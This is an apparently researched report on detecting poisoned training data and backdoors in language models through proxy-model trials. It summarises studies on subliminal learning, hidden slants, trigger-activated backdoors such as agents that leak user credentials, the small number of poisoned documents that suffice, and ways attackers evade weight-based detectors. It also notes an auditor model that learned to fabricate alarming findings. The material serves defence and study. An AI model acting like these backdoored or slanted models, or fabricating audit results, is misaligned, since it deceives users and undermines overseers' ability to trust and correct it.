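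Suppose the position for other prompts is always 1.5 units lower than for prompts like the training data. A trait that appears in 50% of answers to prompts like the training data would then appear in about 7% of answers to other prompts. If it appeared in 16% of answers to prompts like the training data, it would appear in only 0.6% of answers to other prompts, and a tester who collected 100 of those answers would more likely than not see no sign of it.

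### A slant towards a person or product

An attacker may want something much milder than a malicious model, such as one that speaks well of a particular product. In *Insider Training*, a study from the AI safety research programme LASR Labs, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues hid this kind of slant in an otherwise normal training run, meant to make the answers of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 more concise. The poisoned data also taught the model to like either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

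The researchers poisoned supervised fine-tuning using *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through generated text that does not visibly contain the trait. They poisoned reinforcement learning by manipulating some of the prompts and the scores that the model received for its answers.

Two simple tests then measured the slant. The first contained 50 differently worded requests for the model to name its favourite animal or country. The second contained 50 questions that made it choose between the target and an alternative. Before training, the model never named the target as its favourite and chose it in about 20% of the comparisons.

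Both methods raised the second figure above 40% for both targets within 120 training steps. Supervised poisoning needed a dose of 75% to succeed, and reinforcement-learning poisoning needed 25%. The first test was less reliable. The model began to name the target as its favourite in only two of the four cases, so a team that asked only about favourites would have missed the other two.

Scores on MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by 10 to 15 points in the poisoned runs. The drop might alert a team to a problem, but training a model to give very short answers could also lower its score. The team would need a baseline model trained on clean, concise answers to separate the two effects.

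The study tested three defences, all of which filtered the data. One used an AI judge to find suspicious themes, one counted words to find unusually frequent ones, and one searched for examples with unusual meanings. The filters caught only 2% to 16% of the poisoned examples in the supervised training data, and the slant was as strong after filtering as before. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from.

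The filters did better against the reinforcement-learning poison, catching between 6% and 68% of it. The highest figure was for turkeys, a rare subject in the original data. For the United Kingdom, filtering weakened the attack no more than removing a random 10% of the examples. The word filter also had trouble with unfamiliar clean data. When the researchers set it to flag 10% of clean examples, it flagged 77.6% of a harmless dataset that developers use to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

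A trial run could have caught what these filters missed, since answers to the comparison questions showed a clear slant. But the researchers knew what to ask about. A team vetting an unfamiliar dataset would have little reason to ask about turkeys. It could instead ask about hundreds of companies, countries and public figures, though this would produce more false alarms.

### False alarms in behaviour tests

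A model's preferences shift during fine-tuning even when nobody has tampered with the data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on data written without any favourite animal in mind. The probability that a model would name a given animal still rose or fell, and for some animals it rose sharply before falling back. It fluctuated most for the animals the model had favoured at the start. The correlation between starting probability and later fluctuation was 0.83 in one set of experiments and 0.87 in another.

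This is one more reason to compare the proxy model with baseline models rather than with the starting checkpoint. The team should also expect larger chance differences for popular answers, so a rise of five points might mean little for a common answer like dogs but a lot for a rare one like turkeys.

The same is true of misalignment. In *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, researchers fine-tuned models on harmless but odd data, including a set of answers expressing a taste for toilet humour and similar subjects. Standard tests classed 4.5% of the coherent answers from the model trained on that set as misaligned, and 5.9% of those from a model trained on another harmless dataset. Earlier researchers had reported about 4% after training on insecure code.

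If the candidate data has a strange style, the baseline data should probably have a strange style too. Otherwise the proxy model could fail the test because of the style alone. Reading the flagged answers would also help, because an automatic grader may give similar scores to a tasteless joke and an offer to help with a crime.

### Looking at the activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can change before its answers do. Wang and colleagues studied activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates them into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas.

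One feature stood out in the misaligned models. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This suggests that the feature helps cause the misaligned behaviour.

For both code and health advice, the feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the behaviour test still gave a score of zero. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model passed the main misalignment test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

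An informal experiment on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, found a similar gap. The experimenter trained the models on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice and compared each one's activations with those of a model trained only on good advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, the activations moved 28% as far as they did when all of it was bad. The original behaviour questions detected a change only at 100%, and a set of questions optimised for detection did so at 50%.

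This was a small exploratory test. A change in activations is weak evidence of poisoning by itself, because harmless training changes them too. A team would first have to measure how much activations normally differ between two clean models.

Nghiem and colleagues tried to separate harmful from harmless movement by measuring it along seven *directions* in the model's activations, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. To find the harmlessness direction, for example, they recorded the activations after instructions to be safe and after instructions to ignore safety. They then took the difference between the two averages and scaled it to a length of 1.

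During fine-tuning, they regularly ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and calculated:

change in trait = (average activations now − average activations at the start) · trait direction

The dot stands for a dot product, which measures how far the activations have moved in that direction. A statistical model then used all seven changes to predict how often the language model would give misaligned answers. The researchers counted a language model as dangerous if it actually gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

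This monitor was calibrated on four datasets and tested on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, about 4 out of 217, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged the danger no later than the behaviour test did.

Total movement would have been a poor guide to misalignment. Two Llama models had moved almost equally far along the main direction of change, yet one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Only the full set of seven measurements distinguished them. The monitor may also need to be recalibrated for a different type of model or a longer training run, which means deliberately training some misaligned models as examples.

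### Reading a change without knowing its subject

The methods so far look for a kind of change that someone has already described. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tried to discover what a model had learned without such a description. They ran the model on random web text before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in its activations over the first five tokens. One technique translates this difference into related words. Another adds an amplified version of it to the model's activations as the model writes, which pushes the model to produce text similar to its fine-tuning data.

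In some cases, the related words clearly reflected the fine-tuning. They included "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking, and "cat" and "kitty" for one that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. An AI agent that had these clues and could question each model five times identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. Agents that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 chances.

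However, nearly all the training data for these models was about one subject. The researchers next mixed ordinary web text into a set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding just 4,000 web documents made the traces much weaker. Once there was as much web text as false material, the agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. In one model, the web text also made the false facts harder to learn, but this effect was much smaller in the others. Broad fine-tuning, such as that used to produce a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace.

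This limits the method as a check on candidate data, where poison is likely to make up far less than half. The method should work best on a small dataset with a single hidden purpose. The toxic persona feature responded when 5% of the data was poisoned, but the researchers had found it by studying models that were already badly misaligned, and a faint change seems much easier to detect when one knows which feature to check.

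### Persona vectors and the data itself

A direction that represents a character trait is also called a *persona vector*. A team can use one to estimate a dataset's effect before training on it. For each example, the team gives the prompt to the starting model and compares the model's answer with the one in the dataset. If the dataset's answer lies further along the "evil" direction, training on it will probably push the model in that direction.

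Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the prompt, y is the dataset's answer and y′ is the model's own answer. The letter a stands for the activations that each prompt and answer produce. If the dataset's answer scores 2.1 along the vector and the model's own answer scores 0.4, the example's score is the difference, 1.7. An answer that the model would have given anyway scores close to zero, and training on it would change the model little.

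Kowal and colleagues tested such scores on datasets in which half the examples were bad. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, it became considerably less evil or flattering. Training on only the highest-scoring examples made it worse. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for *influence functions*, an established method that estimates how each example changes the model's weights. A simpler version of the scoring, which skips the model's own answer, took 57 seconds.

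Scores like these could help a team plan its trial. If the candidate data scores high for flattery, the behaviour tests should include many questions that invite flattery. The team should look at the highest-scoring examples as well as the average, since a few hundred bad examples would barely move the average of a large dataset.

The method may also suit data meant for pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B could still change the behaviour of the finished chat model. A team could therefore compute its vectors from a partly trained checkpoint. The team would still have to choose the traits in advance, and there may be no vector for a trait such as preferring one supplier's software.

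### How much a clean result rules out

A clean loss result makes it unlikely that the data is badly broken or that poison has damaged the model's general ability to predict text. It provides very little evidence about whether poison has changed the advice the model gives or the products it recommends.

The team can estimate how common a behaviour could still be after a test fails to find it. If the behaviour appears in none of n independent answers, its true rate on questions of that kind is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). After 800 answers with no bad ones, the rate could still be almost 0.4%. A production model that receives a million such questions a day could then give more than 3,000 bad answers daily. The estimate applies only to the kinds of questions the team asked, so it puts no limit on bad answers about fishing if none of the questions were about fishing.

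Clean activations can rule out smaller shifts, but only in the traits the team measured and with a monitor that has worked on similar models. An open-ended search for traces rules out less, because ordinary data can hide the traces. And if no prompt contains a backdoor's trigger, the activations may look as normal as the answers.

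## Can a trial find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

Ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. Researchers have developed several ways to search for the trigger, or for traces of it inside the model, and some work well on small models. But most work best when the trigger is a fixed string, and researchers have tested them mainly on backdoors planted during fine-tuning.

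### How well a backdoor can hide

The clearest measurements come from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues. In their experiment, command-line agents kept a backdoor through clean post-training. The pretraining data was 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison, and the researchers repeated each poisoned run with three seeds. They used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from that company's staff.

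Hu and colleagues tested each agent on about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and made 32 attempts at each prompt. The main results count a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 attempts included the attacker's command, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. These are the averages after all post-training, for the more effective of two kinds of poison:

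| Model size | File path: at least once in 32 attempts | File path: single attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

So even a tester who knows the trigger needs many attempts. With one attempt per prompt, the smallest model would show the file-path backdoor in fewer than 1% of its answers. Across the three runs at that size, success rates over 32 attempts ranged from 0.5% to 30.6%.

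Without the trigger, the poisoned models showed almost no sign of the poisoning. On a standard set of 300 command-line requests, none of the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command at any stage of post-training. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within one point of the clean model's at every size (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest). After post-training, the largest poisoned models got the start of the command right 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model, so a team choosing between them on that score would have picked a poisoned one.

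### Testing before the model can chat

The backdoor was also much harder to detect before fine-tuning, even with the trigger in the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter models responded to the file-path trigger on 2.9% of prompts after pretraining alone and on 55.9% after fine-tuning. For the rare string in the largest models, the rate rose from 0.4% to 13.1%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early rates to the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. A model does not learn this template until fine-tuning. The later stages of post-training changed the success rates only slightly.

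These are averages, and one of the three largest models already responded to the file-path trigger on 85% of prompts after pretraining, while the other two stayed below 5%. A trial that stops after pretraining might catch a backdoor, but it could easily miss one that will appear as soon as the production model is trained to chat.

### What a run of clean answers proves

The 3/n estimate for a behaviour that never appears in n tests comes from a short calculation. If a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no bad answer in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

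(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean answers, the limit is about 1%. Asking each of the 300 prompts 32 times would produce 9,600 answers, but it would not lower the limit to 3/9,600, because the test would still cover only 300 of the prompts a user might type.

The limit applies only to the kind of prompt tested, and the trigger may be very rare in those prompts. Suppose it appears in one request in a million and activates the backdoor half the time. A team sampling real requests would need about 6 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor at least once. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary requests, sampling them will never reveal the backdoor. A low average rate doesn't hinder the attacker, who can supply the trigger.

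Prompts that resemble the triggered ones are more useful. When Hu and colleagues replaced the rare string with a harmless identifier and left the rest of the task unchanged, some poisoned agents still produced the command, in at most 0.06% of attempts, while the clean models never did. At that rate, a team would need roughly 5,000 attempts on similar tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. That is feasible with a small model, but the team would have to guess the kind of task and recognise the command when it appeared.

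A file-path trigger might be easier to hit by accident. If the company named in the path tested the proxy model on its own employees' past requests, some of those requests would probably contain the trigger, while another company's would not. Drawing test prompts from the place where the production model will be used is therefore an easy precaution against an attack on that place.

### Looking for the trigger in the data

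Unlike someone inspecting a downloaded model, a team running a trial has the training data, which usually contains the trigger. With a fine-tuning dataset, the team could give the dataset's prompts to both the proxy model and the baseline model and look for groups of prompts on which their answers differ oddly. In AISLE's example, the kernel code in the dataset would set off the backdoor, and the extra log line would appear only in the proxy model's answers.

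No published work seems to test this approach on language models. It would be awkward to apply to pretraining data, which consists of documents rather than prompts with answers. Most differences between the two models would also be harmless, since the proxy model is supposed to learn from the data. Hu and colleagues also cite work showing that a trigger need not appear explicitly in the pretraining text. The file-path backdoor worked almost as well on new paths (92.0% after fine-tuning) as on paths copied from the poison (92.2%), so a search for one exact path would have found only one instance of the trigger.

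### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

Microsoft's backdoor scanner searches the finished model instead. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

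The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output and tries each of them in front of ordinary prompts. It scores a string on three effects:

- The model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows up in its *attention*, the mechanism that controls how much one part of a text influences the processing of another.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
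- The output differs from what the model writes without the string.

The scanner produces a ranked list of possible triggers. It does not have to find the exact one, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Backdoors that respond to partial triggers would help a team that uses a small proxy model, although Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size.

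The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm (Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*). It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. It found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that had learned to write insecure code, which is a more varied behaviour (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, which covers the sizes a team would use in a trial. But the method assumes that the model learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, and a model may memorise poison in pretraining data less strongly.

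A team that has the candidate data could perhaps skip the first step by taking recurring strings directly from the data and scoring them on the proxy model with the scanner's method. This would avoid relying on the model's memory, but the team would have many more strings to check.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether any would reveal the backdoor. Only one was related to it, a question about the title of the fourth book, and that question would not have triggered it. They did not use the scanner's full range of sampling settings, but with so few related texts there would be no recurring string to find. A trigger can also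 be a style of writing. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a backdoor triggered by requests written in heavy Gen Z slang.

Knowing what a backdoor does helps less than one might expect in finding its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knew the bad behaviour and wanted to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They looked for changes to the model's activations that would produce the behaviour without the trigger, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

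*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, similarly found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor. A flag may be enough for a trial, because the team can hold back a dataset without knowing the trigger, as long as the same technique does not also flag the baseline models.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

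Two studies from November 2026 look for the backdoor in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Khilar subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned to respond to a particular token, that token should get an unusually high score.

The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to raise the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes at least five clean models and converts each token's score to:

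standard score = (score in the suspect model − average score in the clean models) ÷ standard deviation in the clean models

For a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models of about 360 million parameters.

This method suits a trial unusually well because the proxy model can be small, the team has the original checkpoint, and the several baseline models it is already training can serve as the clean comparison. The perfect score is narrow evidence, though, because the models had learned a simple task about capital cities, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

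Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several kinds of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model, including one triggered by the topic of the prompt. Their best method translates the weight changes into lists of words that the altered model became more likely to produce. In 11 of 12 settings, it ranked a word describing the backdoor among the first ten. The researchers chose the words to look for in advance, so the score can be used to compare methods but does not show how often a person reading the lists would notice the right word.

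They also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A related method, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. It had found a string the model had learned to recognise, whether or not it did any harm. The team would still have to put each candidate string into some prompts and check how the model responds.

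Attackers who know about these methods can defeat them. In Khilar's tests, one such attacker reduced the detection rate to zero without weakening the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues designed two evasions, and no single method they tried withstood both. But all these attackers controlled how the model was trained. In a trial, the team trains the proxy model itself and the attacker controls only the data, so the attacker can't use those tricks directly. This makes weight comparison more promising for vetting a dataset than for vetting a downloaded model. Nobody seems to have measured how well it works at low doses of poisoned data, or after pretraining, which changes far more of the model than a narrow round of fine-tuning.

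### Learning from thousands of small models

An older idea is to train a detector on examples of poisoned models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* for small classifiers of images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. For each task, they trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored small models as examples, and called them all "shadow models". They randomly varied the trigger, its position and the share of training data poisoned (5% to 50%) so that the detector would not learn to recognise just one attack.

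The detector, called a *meta-classifier*, sends a model ten test inputs and examines the answers, without looking inside the model. Training adjusts both the meta-classifier and the ten inputs to better separate clean models from backdoored ones, and none of the inputs needs to contain the real trigger.

Given one backdoored model and one clean model, the detector rated the backdoored one as more suspicious about 97% of the time on average, and 89% of the time for film reviews. It needed 2% as much data as the original training set. It also detected some kinds of attack that were not among its examples.

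Xu and colleagues tried a version that needs less computation. It is trained only on clean models and flags any model that looks different from them. On film reviews, it did no better than guessing. That is discouraging for a trial that has only clean baseline models for comparison, and it suggests that it would help to also train a few proxy models with known, harmless backdoors.

The text triggers in these experiments were one or two random words, and the classifiers only had to decide whether a review was positive. A language model can give countless different answers, so ten test inputs would capture far less of its behaviour. Training thousands of language models, even small ones, would also take much more compute. The detector gave good results on two image tasks with only 128 models of each kind, but that is still a lot of training runs for one dataset.

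### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In controlled tests, probes almost perfectly distinguished when a backdoored model was about to misbehave from when it was not, scoring above 99% on the measure that Xu and colleagues used. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that this worked even with probes built from generic pairs of contrasting prompts that contained no information about the trigger.

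Testers can use the probe without knowing the trigger, but the trigger has to be in the input when the probe takes its reading, because the backdoor is otherwise inactive. This makes the result less useful for a trial. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a tester to have prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe could be valuable after deployment, when users or attackers supply the inputs, and testers could run it over the candidate data's prompts during a trial.

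A probe also has to measure the right thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model with a harmless backdoor from pretraining, in which nine Latin tokens make the model switch from English to French. Even with the trigger in the prompt, probes for language classified the model's internal state as English through most of its later layers. The signal for the switch was present, but in a direction the probes did not measure.

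Finding the signal does not necessarily let you control the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the model's response. Other features did control it, and removing them could suppress the language switch.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a generic probe could be used to disable backdoors. The experiment took the direction measured by a probe that Anthropic had built from six questions, and pushed the activations of 16 backdoored models, with up to 8 billion parameters, along it. This worked no better than pushing in random directions, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction calculated from the trigger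 worked better, but this requires knowing the trigger, and finding it is the harder problem. Because the experiment was about disabling backdoors, it doesn't contradict the earlier success in detecting them. But a team should not count on neutralising an unknown backdoor with a generic probe and then using the data anyway.

### Automated auditors

An *automated auditor* is an AI agent that questions another model and tries to work out what is wrong with it. Unlike a fixed set of test questions, it can follow up on odd answers.

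In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test such auditors. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length, then makes ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examine activations helped less. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest.

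One of the 14 behaviours works much like a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through conversation. It did far better with a tool that makes the target model write the user's messages, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor then claimed to work for different companies and noticed the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models' tendency to reproduce their training prompts.

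A trial would differ from AuditBench in several ways. The main AuditBench results come from a model with 70 billion parameters, much larger than a typical proxy model, and a small model may show the behaviour less clearly. The doses were also high. In one training method, half of the 6,000 conversations demonstrated the behaviour. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models further to hide the behaviour, because before this many of them admitted to it when asked. It takes almost no effort to ask a proxy model whether it has any unusual habits, and to ask the baseline model the same question in case the proxy makes up an answer.

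These agents risk making false accusations. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an auditor for finding worrying behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming results. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and used models with nothing to find in half of the training cases. The resulting version of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The trained Haiku also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It learned to run controlled experiments, changing one part of a situation at a time, instead of pressing for a confession.

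A cheaper and more careful auditor would be useful for trials, since a team could run it many times on both the proxy model and the baseline. However, the auditor was trained on target models whose hidden behaviours were written into their instructions, not learned from poisoned data. It also did well on AuditBench's fine-tuned models, but none of their behaviours depends on a rare string. An auditor that changes one detail at a time might discover that a model favours a certain company or topic, but it is very unlikely to type ten particular rare characters by chance.

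## Which data must the trial include?

A trial should include all of a suspect source where possible, because a small sample may contain too little poison to change the proxy model. The team should test the source twice, once alone and once mixed with the other data planned for the production training run. Clean data can hide some kinds of poison, and in recent experiments, clean data also activated poison that had almost no effect alone.

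### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the data. If the percentage determined the result, a random sample would be a good substitute for the whole source, because the sample would contain about the same percentage of poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their standard amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, which taught the model to write gibberish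 after a particular string. They ran every combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents with three seeds.

The test compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 passages with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly garbled text. No model learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size learned it from 250, with perplexity rising by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

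Anthropic, which took part in the study, published curves showing that the trigger has little effect until a model has been trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, after which the effect rises steeply. A model trained on half the poisoned documents needed for the trigger to work may therefore show no sign of poisoning.

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, saw a similar jump when they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on lists of numbers written by a model that flatters its users. GPT-2 became much more flattering at about 250 lists, and further lists changed it little. This is weaker evidence because they scored the answers with a simple automatic measure of text similarity.

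Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the amount of poison needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^m)

Here N is the size of the dataset and m is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

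In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) also found that a small, constant number of poisoned examples was enough. They studied a safety classifier, a model that flags dangerous requests (here, ones related to biological harm), and trained it on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. At every size, 32 poisoned examples made it pass nearly all harmful requests that contained the trigger. In single runs with one of Anthropic's internal datasets, 32 poisoned examples worked on 67 of 100 test requests, and 128 worked on all of them.

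Some backdoors need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to send out its user's credentials once the date reached a certain year. In 161 training runs with different amounts of poisoned and clean data, the agent never learned the backdoor reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000.

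Near that boundary, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same amounts of data ended with almost identical losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. This is another reason to train several proxy models with different seeds, since any one of them might not learn a backdoor that the production model would.

These results don't establish a safe number of poisoned documents. That number depends on the behaviour and how the model is trained, and Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

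### How a sample can miss the poison

If a source contains K poisoned documents and a team trains its proxy model on a random share p of the source, the sample will contain about p × K poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents and a 1% sample, that is two or three. Since 100 were too few for every model that Souly and colleagues trained, the proxy model will almost certainly not learn the backdoor. The trial will pass, and the production model will learn the backdoor when the team trains it on the whole source.

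This table gives the expected number of poisoned documents in a sample:

| Share of the source in the trial | 250 in the source | 1,000 in the source | 10,000 in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 125 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

For a backdoor like the gibberish one, 100 poisoned documents would probably be too few and 250 would probably be enough. A 1% sample would contain 250 only if the source had about 25,000. A trial on a small sample will therefore miss an attacker who plants only as many as the production model needs.

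If a source contains 250 poisoned documents, a 1% sample of it has a 92% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). That could help a reviewer who reads the whole sample and knows what to look for, but not a team that relies on the proxy model's behaviour.

Dividing a source into parts creates the same difficulty. After a bad result, a team might test each half of the source separately to find the documents responsible. If 250 documents are responsible, each half will contain about 125 of them, and both halves could pass.

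Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training one model on a sample of a poisoned source and another on the whole source. The conclusion is an inference, but it is close to what the pretraining experiments tested, since they compared 100 and 250 poisoned documents in otherwise similar data.

The near-constant number also helps defenders. If the amount of clean data hardly matters, a trial can leave out most of the production model's other training data and still reveal the backdoor, as long as it includes the whole suspect source. This could save a lot of compute, although covering a very large source would still require a lot.

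### When the percentage matters

The effect of some poison does seem to depend on its share of the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poison that makes a model favour a particular person, country or religion without any trigger. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 on datasets that promoted Catholicism and counted how often it named Catholicism as its favourite religion. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had as strong an effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference when their share stayed at 40%.

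A random sample would keep this signal. If 40% of a million examples were poisoned, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 2,000 poisoned examples, which is the same mixture that worked in the experiment.

The difference likely arises because clean examples counteract a general slant but not a backdoor. Training on a neutral answer about religion makes the model less likely to favour Catholicism. But a clean document without a trigger doesn't show the model how to respond when the trigger appears, so adding more of them changes little.

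This explanation doesn't fit every result. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on training with people's preferences, in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. The comparison in *Phantom Transfer* also covered only one target and two dataset sizes. A team vetting new data won't know which pattern the poison follows, but testing the whole source preserves both the number and the percentage of poisoned examples.

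### Poison that needs clean data

The other decision is whether to test the source alone. Such a test can miss some poison, even though no other data dilutes it. Clarke and colleagues found that some poison has little or no effect until it is mixed with clean data. They called this *homeopathic learning*, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning, which normally works only if the two models share a base model. They told Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the poisoned data contained no German. For the clean data, the same model continued lists for users with other names or no name, without being told to use German.

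A new copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of the poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000 poisoned ones, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the user was Michael and never when the user had another name.

The extra training did not cause the change, since a model trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave no German answers. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

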